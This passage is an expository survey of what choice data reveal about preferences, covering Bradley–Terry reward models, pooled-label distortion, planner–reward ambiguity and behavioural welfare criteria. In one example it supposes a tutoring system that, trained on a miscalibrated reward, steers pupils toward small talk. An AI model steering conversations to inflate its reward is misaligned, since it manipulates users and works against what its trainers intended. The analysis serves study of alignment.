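different patterns of rival behaviour, rounded up to a whole number, where M is the number of states and B is the number of combinations of actions the rivals can take. With two states and one rival that is either in or out, this comes to three. Two patterns aren't enough because some payoffs that the firm receives whatever it does average out to the same constant under both. Assumptions about the payoffs can reduce these requirements, for instance if profit depends only on how many rivals are active and not on which ones.

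Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee a useful estimate, because the patterns may be too similar. If a rival enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three groups of markets, it supplies three patterns, but the payoffs have almost no effect on the differences in the firm's behaviour between groups. When the differences between patterns are ten times smaller, an analyst needs about 100 times as much data to estimate payoffs that depend on each rival separately with the same precision, and about 10,000 times as much for payoffs that depend on two rivals jointly. This is a sampling limit, but in practice it may be no better than an identification limit.

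Liu and Lin tested how much could be learned from American Airlines' route entry decisions about its payoffs when Southwest is present or absent. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 route-quarter observations in which both airlines appear, so its presence varied little. They divided the data into states in five ways, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour varied no more between groups of routes than would be expected by chance. In their main analysis, some payoff differences that depend on Southwest passed the test for identification, but the most precisely estimated of these still had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour covered a range of 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

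## Pairwise comparisons: what a reward model recovers

The softmax rule that describes a maintenance manager's choices also describes how a person picks the better of two chatbot responses. Developers use the rule to turn these picks into reward scores. The size of the gaps between scores depends on why people's answers vary, and several explanations can fit the same answers.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

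The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score r. When a labeller compares responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 75 percent chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90 percent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. In its original form, each competitor has a positive strength and wins with a probability equal to its share of the pair's total strength. The score is the logarithm of that strength.

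A reward model is a neural network that computes this score from the text of the prompt and the response. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. The loss for each label is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If that probability was 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1, and if it was 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3. Because the same network scores every response, it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

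The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Ten responses have 45 pairwise win rates but only nine independent score differences, so the formula rules out most patterns of win rates, including the cycles discussed earlier.

The formula belongs to a family that economists call random utility models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option makes a fluctuating impression, and that a person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression when they choose. He assumed the fluctuations were normally distributed. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the strength formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. Daniel McFadden later connected the two approaches for economists. If each option's utility has its own independent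 Gumbel shock, as in Rust's model of bus engines, the difference between two shocks has a logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities follow Luce's formula.

Luce's axiom can fail when options resemble each other. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time. If the city adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, although nothing about driving has changed.

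Developers in 2026 also use other training signals. Fang and colleagues list methods with other noise curves, methods based on classification, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### The scale comes from the noise

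Suppose A beats B 75 percent of the time, and B beats C 75 percent of the time. The reward gap between A and C is then twice the gap between A and B. If the noise is logistic, doubling the gap squares the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90 percent of the time. If the noise is normal, doubling the gap gives 91.1 percent. Separating these predictions by two standard errors would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C, even if we already knew the two 75 percent rates exactly. Real preference datasets typically have one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025).

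The choice of noise matters more for lopsided pairs. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and beats D 99.6 percent of the time, the reward gap between A and D is 5 times the gap between A and B under logistic noise, but 3.9 times under normal noise. Both models fit the two rates exactly.

Some cardinal information doesn't depend on the exact shape of the noise. If the win rate depends only on the gap and rises with it, equal rates mean equal gaps, so B is halfway between A and C in the first example. With enough items, the win rates could even determine the shape of the noise curve. Fang and colleagues mention recent work that leaves the curve unspecified.

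But this still assumes that one curve applies to every pair. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size. This happens because a win rate measures a difference relative to the noise in judging it, and people can judge some trivial differences very reliably.

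### Noisy and noiseless labels

Skalse and colleagues worked out what can be recovered about step-by-step rewards from comparisons when labellers follow the softmax rule exactly, the noise level is known, and every pair has unlimited labels. If labellers compare all possible stretches of behaviour, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur, including its scale and zero point. The zero point comes from comparisons with an empty stretch, which has zero reward. At the noise level used above, a step that is preferred to the empty stretch 73 percent of the time has a reward of 1.

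If people compare only complete histories that begin in a possible starting state, their comparisons can't show whether potential shaping has been added to the reward, provided the potential is the same in every starting state. Such shaping changes every history's total by the same amount. The comparisons also can't determine the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach.

Labellers who never make mistakes reveal only how they rank histories, much as a perfect demonstrator does, because a slightly better history wins as reliably as a vastly better one. Labellers who press the wrong button 10 percent of the time, regardless of the pair, also reveal only a ranking, like the agents in the wind model. Skalse and colleagues stress that their cardinal results rely heavily on the exact form of the noise.

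A reward model produces gaps between scores even when its labels contain only an order. If labellers always prefer A to B, widening the gap between the two scores always improves the fit, so no finite gap is best. In practice, the gap depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large scores. Suppose labellers always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. If they compare each pair equally often and training penalizes the squares of the scores, then by symmetry the fitted score for "I don't know" is exactly halfway between the other two, however harmful a wrong answer would be.

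This matters when a chatbot isn't sure of its answer, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which risks to take, as the example of the robot and its three histories showed. The halfway score for admitting ignorance implies that the chatbot should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. For a question about a drug dose, the true value of admitting ignorance might be 95 percent of the way from a wrong answer to a right one, and the chatbot should then answer only if that likelihood is above 95 percent.

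Labellers could supply the missing number by comparing "I don't know" with gambles between a right and a wrong answer. Skalse and colleagues show that enough comparisons between lotteries determine the values of histories up to scale and origin.

### Constants and scale in training

After fitting a reward model, developers usually train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the language model before this training. The penalty is a positive number λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference model. The calculation that produced the softmax rule for entropy-seeking agents now gives

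π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the trained model does not change. This is true even if the constant differs between prompts.

Changing the scale of the scores affects the trained model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and training shifts the split to 75/25, or odds of 3 to 1. Doubling every score squares the odds to 9 to 1, a 90/10 split. Halving λ has the same effect, so a developer can compensate for an arbitrary scale by trying several values of λ and inspecting the results.

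A single λ can't compensate for scales that differ between prompts. If labellers judge spelling more reliably than medical accuracy, the fitted reward gaps may be too large for spelling relative to medicine, and training will then put too much weight on spelling. Whitfill and Slocum prove that when a person's preferences between whole language models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the rewards that represent them are unique up to one positive factor shared by all prompts and a separate additive constant for each prompt. Such preferences therefore determine the relative scale of rewards on different prompts.

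Direct preference optimisation solves the formula for the reward in terms of the policy. The constant for each prompt cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so their reward gap equals λ times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model directly.

The constants do matter for some other uses of the scores. If a company sends every response that scores below 2 to a human reviewer, it may flag good responses to one prompt and miss bad responses to another. The constants also matter when a response influences the next prompt. Suppose a reward model scores every response to small talk 3 points higher than any response to an algebra question. If a developer trains a tutoring system to maximise its total score over a conversation, the training will favour steering pupils towards small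 talk, although no labeller compared the two topics.

### One wavering rater or a divided population

Most datasets pool labels from many people. If A beats B 75 percent of the time, each rater may waver between the two, or three quarters of the raters may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. A reward model fits the same reward gap of 1.1 in both cases, though in the second the raters might all feel strongly. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases.

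Random utility theory can describe either case as a distribution over preferences. The economist Peter Fishburn showed that, in general, different distributions can produce the same choice frequencies (Lin 2026, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*). Suppose there are two complete responses, one formal and one casual, and two sketchy responses, also one formal and one casual. Everyone prefers either complete response to either sketchy one. In one population, half the people prefer the formal version in both pairs and half prefer the casual version in both. In another, half prefer the formal version of the complete response but the casual version of the sketchy one, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Both populations choose with the same frequencies from every menu.

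We could distinguish these populations by recording each person's choice of style in both pairs. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the same point about choices under risk, where data on joint choices across several menus can improve identification.

If everyone has a consistent ranking, pooled win rates are constrained even without a noise formula. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses the constraints for three options, known as the triangle inequalities. If 75 percent of people prefer A to B and 75 percent prefer B to C, at least half must hold both preferences and therefore prefer A to C. The rate for A against C can be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 90 percent, but every other value in that range is equally consistent with the other two win rates.

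Choices between lotteries reveal much more if everyone maximises expected utility. Suppose we set each person's utility to 0 for nothing and 1 for 100 pounds. The share of people who choose a certain 30 pounds over a chance p of winning 100 pounds is the share whose utility for 30 pounds is above p. Varying p reveals the whole distribution of utilities for 30 pounds. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice frequencies identify the distribution of preferences for any finite number of prizes.

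Lin extends this result to people who also dislike disappointment, but shows that it fails for another well-known generalisation of expected utility once there are four or more prizes. In any case, fixing two points on each person's utility scale at 0 and 1 doesn't make utilities comparable between people.

Assuming a small number of rater types can also help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, study a population with two types of rater, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. Five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns: four score gaps for each type and the share of raters who belong to one of them. Four responses give only six win rates for seven unknowns. They prove that with five or more responses, the win rates determine both sets of scores and the shares, except in a set of cases with measure zero, which scores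 drawn at random would almost never produce. The result requires unlimited data and exactly two types.

### The average that pooled labels conceal

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled labels generally doesn't recover even the population's average utility. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others.

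Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, for an average win rate of 70 percent, so the reward model scores B above A. If the developer had left out C, the model would have scored A above B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so training removes this information. If four fifths of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it and one fifth gain 10, showing it raises average utility by 1.2. If the one fifth gain only 2, showing it lowers average utility by 0.4. The labels are the same in both cases if everyone always chooses the response they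 prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can always recover even the order of average utilities from such data. An algorithm can recover the order under further assumptions, for example if people's deviations from the average are independent, follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every response, and can be arbitrarily small.

They proposed having the reward model predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of the predicted distribution reduced this to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.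 Predicting a distribution helps to detect disagreement and avoid responses that some raters would strongly oppose, but it can't recover average utility when the labels don't contain that information.

### How much utility comparisons can cost

If each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, pooled labels carry some information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a method can still lose. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1 and let β measure how reliably users choose. When β is 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

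Suppose β is 5 and about 20 percent of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority choose the special response almost every time, while the majority choose against it only 62 percent of the time. These tendencies cancel, so every pair of responses ties at 50 percent. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but nobody can tell from the win rates which response is special. If there are many responses, any method that uses only these win rates will probably choose one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower than that of the best.

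Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The limit rises as users become more reliable, for the same reason that error-free labellers reveal only an order. The two groups of users in the example also form one of the special cases in which Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't apply.

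Standard reward models can do much worse than this limit. With the usual constraint on moving away from the reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially in β. Suppose labellers mostly compare responses *a* and *b* with a third response *c*, and rarely with each other. The scores of *a* and *b* then depend mainly on how each does against *c*. But if the reference model almost never produces *c*, training can only shift probability between *a* and *b*, and their scores may rank them in the wrong order.

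Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, without using a single score. It works as if two players were competing to produce the preferred response. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion matches the lower limit, whichever pairs the labellers compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the same guarantee and includes training with a penalty instead of a fixed constraint. The guarantee is for the worst case, so it doesn't show that Nash learning gives higher average utility for every population.

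### Assumptions and data that reduce the loss

Later work has looked for conditions under which developers can do better. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) first shows that, in a linear model with normally distributed differences between responses, standard fitting produces a reward proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. People whose choices vary more get more weight, so someone who feels strongly, and therefore chooses consistently, gets little.

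Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a response to its alternative by 1 unit, and 30 percent prefer the alternative by 3 units. The alternative is better on average by 0.2 units, but the response wins 53 percent of comparisons. If the minority's preference grew from 3 units to 100, the response would still win 51 percent.

Aouad and colleagues show that the order of average utilities can be recovered if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every group whose utilities deviate from the average, an equally large group deviates in the opposite direction by the same amounts. The majority then prefers whichever response has the higher average utility. Their method replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with one that counts only how often the model's order agrees with the labels. In tests on simulated raters calibrated to real people, whose disagreement was not assumed to be symmetric, the method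 reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It wouldn't help in the example above, where disagreement is lopsided and the majority prefers the worse response. Outside linear models, it also recovers only the order of average utilities, while training with a penalty depends on the gaps between them.

Another approach is to give different people different responses. If half the users value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way, any fixed mixture of the two gives an average utility of one half. A system that knows each user's type can give everyone a utility of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and approaches Gölz and colleagues' optimal guarantee for every group on a list at once, even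 if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on departures from the reference model lets the system always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer must choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If membership is unrelated to taste, the worst-case limit is no better than before. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines which participants or groups account for the loss, which an average can hide.

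### Asking how much better

A developer can also ask labellers how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this is necessary even when only one person's preferences matter. Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error, and another improves the wording of two harmless answers. Each version wins on the prompts it improves. Someone who cares mainly about safety and someone who cares mainly about style could choose the same response on every prompt, yet prefer different versions. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, as a result, no algorithm that uses only these choices can always pick the preferred model.

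For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Stating an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer per pair than only choosing the better response. Models trained with a version of direct preference optimisation that fits these amounts were then compared with models trained by the standard method.

In one experiment, labellers also judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so Whitfill and Slocum could check which model each labeller preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked a preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on ordinary labels did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the amounts led to a preferred model 92 percent of the time and ordinary labels 33 percent. This is the most direct evidence that the amounts contain useful information about trade-offs,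 though it comes from a very simple setting.

In a test with a full chatbot trained on the collected data, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often, in 51.6 and 51.1 percent of held-out cases. The gap widened to 56.7 against 52.8 percent when each case was weighted by the amount labellers would pay. The standard method did better on differences of style, by 66.7 to 55.6 percent. This pattern is consistent with the amounts shifting training towards important improvements without improving the model's judgement of responses in general.

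Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts don't follow the logistic distribution they think the Bradley–Terry model implies. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the logistic assumption is about how judgements of the same pair vary, while amounts collected across thousands of pairs also reflect how much the pairs differ.

The guarantee that the method finds the preferred model assumes that a pound or dollar is worth the same to a labeller whatever the prompt. The labellers never paid, and people often state larger amounts than they would hand over. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would be harmless because it would change only the overall scale, but exaggerating more for medical questions than for spelling would distort the trade-offs the amounts are supposed to measure. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation prevents the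 richest labellers from dominating, but also treats someone who cares a great deal about the responses as if they cared no more than anyone else.

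## Choosers who make mistakes or whose beliefs are unknown

The methods so far assume a rule that links what people want to what they do. Afriat's shoppers buy the best basket they can afford, and Bradley–Terry labellers usually pick the response they value more. Suppose we don't know the rule, and we see an aunt lose every game of chess to her nephew. She may want to win but play badly, be a good player who wants him to win, or not care about the result and move her pieces out of habit. Her moves could be the same in all three cases.

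### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner and a reward fit the person if together they produce the person's policy. The learner in this model already knows the whole policy, so observing the person for longer cannot help.

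The household robot that goes to the kitchen and stays there fits at least three pairs:

| Planner | Reward in the hall | Reward in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the total reward as high as possible | 0 | 1 |
| Makes the total reward as low as possible | 0 | −1 |
| Ignores the reward and goes to the kitchen | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that tried to increase the robot's reward would help it enter the kitchen in the first case, keep it out in the second, and have nothing to do in the third. Every other reward function also fits the robot's behavior, because a planner may ignore the reward.

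Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build pairs of a reward and a planner that fit any behaviour. The first pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, and assumes that the person maximises immediate reward. This implies that someone who burns the toast wanted burnt toast. A second pair reverses the sign of the reward and assumes that the person minimises it. A third combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the person's policy.

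Amin and Singh's experiments don't remove this ambiguity. If an observer unlocks the garden door, a robot that maximises a reward and a robot that minimises the negative of that reward will go to the same room, and they will behave alike in any other house too.

A system that has to act for the person can't protect itself by being cautious, either. Suppose it must choose between two actions, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. Whichever it picks, the other might have been better by 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, which is half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum when any reward is possible.

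### Whether simplicity can pick the right pair

When hypotheses fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann compare pairs by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair.

A program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy with a few more instructions, by applying the planner to the reward. A few instructions also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three artificial pairs. Those pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits the policy. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few instructions, so any sensible account of what a person wants has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite. These results hold for programming languages in which these operations are short, as they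 are in most.

This doesn't yet show that simplicity favours the wrong pair, because the sensible pair might be just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that it is longer. A sensible pair has to specify which behaviour is a mistake and how large the mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program that reproduces the behaviour must include this effect, but it doesn't need to record that the effect is an error while paying more for tastier chocolate is not. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This suggests that the behaviour alone doesn't determine which parts of it are mistakes.

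The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated pair could be the shortest way to produce it. If people pursue goals with limited planning ability, a program that simulates the goals and the planning might be shorter than any other, and the artificial pairs built from it would be slightly longer. A similar construction "explains" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, yet few physicists would stop preferring simple laws because of it. But physicists can also test their laws by predicting the results of new experiments. The planner–reward pairs all predict the same behaviour, so no experiment on behaviour could correct a wrong choice among them.

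The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. But the two hypotheses are only about the same length, and a common way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. A difference of 10 bits would then favour one sign of the reward by about 1,000 to 1. The favoured sign could depend on the programming language rather than the person, because a language whose basic instruction is to minimise a quantity could make the minimising planner shorter.

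Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three artificial pairs, but would allow mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

Looking inside the chooser might help distinguish between explanations of the same choice. In one example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the one better hand. We could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence if we could read her decision procedure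 and knew what each part of it represented, but the latter is hard to establish for a brain.

Most people would wait for a hand in which Alice could see Bob's cards. That test assumes she acts sensibly when she has the facts, which is an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake.

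### Beliefs and the value of money

Economists face a similar problem even when everyone chooses well, because a choice between bets depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Nadia thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 1/2, but a pound is worth twice as much to her in the rain, when she needs a taxi. Owen thinks the chance is 2/3 and values a pound equally in any weather. Offered a choice between 10 pounds if it rains and 15 pounds if it stays dry, both choose the first. For Nadia the comparison is 1/2 × 2 × 10 = 10 against 1/2 × 15 = 7.5, and for Owen it is 2/3 × 10 = 6.7 against 1/3 × 15 = 5.

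They will agree about every other bet on the rain too. If *p* is the chance of rain, and a pound is worth *a* in the rain and *b* otherwise, a bet that pays *x* in the rain and *y* in dry weather is worth

p·a·x + (1 − p)·b·y

Choices reveal only the ratio of *pa* to (1 − *p*)*b*, which is 2 for both of them. Any belief *p* strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same bets, as long as *a* and *b* keep that ratio at 2.

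Utility is state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's bets, but the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) cite Kadane and Winkler (1988) and Karni (1999) on people who already have a stake in the event they are betting on. An investor will be poorer if the stock market falls and will probably value money more then, so the investor's bets on the market reflect how much money is worth in each case as well as how likely a fall is thought to be.

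Nadia and Owen would need different advice. If the chance of rain is really 1/2, moving 10 pounds from dry days to rainy ones makes Nadia better off on average and makes no difference to Owen. Their choices after hearing a reliable forecast of 1/2 could distinguish them, because Owen would begin to treat bets on rain and dry weather alike, while Nadia would not change. This is therefore an identification limit, and the forecast removes it if the analyst can assume that both of them believe it.

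Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. A driver who avoids a bridge may hate queues or may overestimate how often they form. Economists usually avoid the question by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong identifying assumption.

### Recovering beliefs from known payoffs

If the analyst knows the payoffs, choices can reveal beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players' serves. The state is the score within the game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the server receives a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Because the reward is fixed, a server who prefers to serve wide at a particular score must believe that doing so gives the better chance of winning. The study also assumes that the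 beliefs can be described with relatively few unknown parameters.

An analyst could check whether the players are mistaken by comparing beliefs recovered this way with the results of past serves. The assumption of rational expectations would rule out such mistakes in advance. The method depends on the payoff being obvious, and it is rarely as obvious outside games. Even in tennis, a player may choose an easier serve to save energy for the next game. An analyst who left energy out of the reward would wrongly infer that the player thought the easier serve was more likely to win.

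### Choices that never conflict

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, observes that standard choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive. Economists have responded in several ways, and the most cautious is to make no claim about why people choose as they do. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, call one option *unambiguously chosen* over another if, roughly, the person never picks the second when the first is available. They use this relation in place of revealed preference to judge welfare.

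Suppose a man always plans on Sunday to exercise on Monday evening, but when Monday comes he watches television. He picks each option over the other at some point, so the criterion doesn't rank them. If he never chooses to do his tax return when exercise or television is available, the criterion ranks both above the tax return.

The criterion assumes that an observed choice deserves respect regardless of the circumstances. It recovers a partial ranking that has no cycles under weak conditions. No other criterion makes more distinctions without overruling some choice. When choices are fully consistent, the criterion agrees with standard welfare economics. Bernheim's later paper *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends it as a way to avoid assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

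The criterion may rank few options for people whose choices often conflict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that it is "not universally discerning" and can need refinement. An analyst might set aside choices that people made on false information, for example, but must then justify which choices to exclude. The criterion also counts any mistake that a person makes every time as a preference. If someone always buys the more expensive of two identical insurance policies, it ranks that policy higher.

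### Options that go unnoticed

People can only choose among the options they notice. Someone who looks at the first page of search results and picks the best hotel on it might have liked a hotel on the second page more. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person has a stable ranking and picks the best of the options they consider. The analyst sees the full menu and the choice, but not which options the person considered.

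Without a further assumption, any ranking fits any choices, because the person might have ignored everything except the option they picked. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the person was ignoring doesn't change which options they consider. They call attention that works this way an *attention filter*. The assumption holds for someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, and for someone who doesn't know that the ignored option exists. It could fail on a crowded shelf, where removing an ignored product may help the shopper notice another.

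The condition lets an observer infer a preference from a change in choice. Suppose a diner chooses pie from a menu of pie, brownie and doughnut, but switches to the doughnut when the kitchen runs out of brownies. Removing the brownie changed the choice, so it must have changed what the diner considered. Under the condition, this means the diner had been considering the brownie. Since the diner chose pie while considering the brownie, they prefer pie to the brownie. Standard theory would treat the same reversal as inconsistent.

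Masatlioglu and colleagues show that their method and Bernheim and Rangel's can reach opposite conclusions. These choices would produce such a conflict:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Pie, brownie, doughnut | Pie |
| Pie, doughnut | Doughnut |
| Brownie, cheesecake, doughnut | Brownie |
| Brownie, doughnut | Doughnut |
| Pie, cheesecake | Cheesecake |
| Pie, cheesecake, doughnut | Doughnut |
| Pie, brownie, cheesecake | Brownie |
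| All four | Brownie |

The first two rows show that the diner prefers pie to the brownie. By the same reasoning, the next two show that they prefer the brownie to cheesecake, so they must also prefer pie to cheesecake. Yet they never choose pie when cheesecake is on the menu, and they choose cheesecake when those are the only two options, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks cheesecake above pie. On the attention model, the diner overlooks the pie whenever cheesecake is on the menu.

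Neither answer follows from the choices alone. The attention model recovers some of the ranking, and some of what the person noticed, but only if attention works as assumed and the ranking is stable. The model is testable because some patterns of choice don't fit any attention filter. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that Bernheim and Rangel would take account of evidence that a person believed they were choosing from a different menu. A restaurant could look for such evidence by pointing out the pie. The owner would also learn whether the pie sells badly because people dislike it or because they don't see it.

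### Mistakes that bets reveal

Kőszegi and Rabin look for mistakes directly. They first make a weak assumption about preferences so that bets reveal beliefs, then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. Where the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that also explains other behaviour.

One way to find the exact probability a woman assigns to tails on the next flip of a coin is to have her name a number *q* between 0 and 1, then draw another number *r* at random from the same range. If *r* is below *q*, she wins a dollar with probability 1 − *r* when the coin lands tails. Otherwise, she wins a dollar with probability *r* when it lands heads. If her probability for tails is *p*, her chance of winning is p(1 − r) with the first bet and (1 − p)r with the second. The first is larger exactly when *p* is greater than *r*, so her best answer is *q* = *p*.

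This works for coins because we can reasonably assume that a dollar is worth the same after heads as after tails. It would fail for Nadia and the rain, because she would answer 2/3 even though she believes the chance is 1/2.

Suppose the woman answers 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. She seems to commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. This belief can lead her to choose less money. After six heads, she may prefer a gamble that pays 80 pounds for heads and 120 for tails to one that pays 120 for heads and 81 for tails, although the coin is fair and the second gamble's smaller prize is a pound larger. If we assumed that her beliefs were correct, this choice would make no sense. But if we use her own probabilities and take her utility to be the square root of the amount, the first gamble is worth 10.05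 and the second 9.88. The same utility fits the choices she makes before seeing any flips, so we can identify both her mistake and her attitude to money from her bets.

One could instead say that she enjoys betting on a change of side and has no false belief. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it is implausible and would tell us little about her other preferences. Suppose that after a run of heads she would rather receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and that after a run of tails she would rather have the reverse. If she commits the gambler's fallacy, we can infer that she likes blueberries more, but if her tastes depend on the coin, we can't infer which fruit she prefers.

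In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) answer the objection that their method needs assumptions choices cannot test by pointing out that the standard approach needs them too, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Suppose a man always gives money when a charity collector knocks. He may enjoy giving, or he may give only to avoid guilt and wish the collector had not come. His donations are the same in both cases. Asking whether he wants the collector to come may not settle it, because saying no could make him feel just as guilty. More generally, any claim about which situations are good for people is compatible with any choices they make within those situations.

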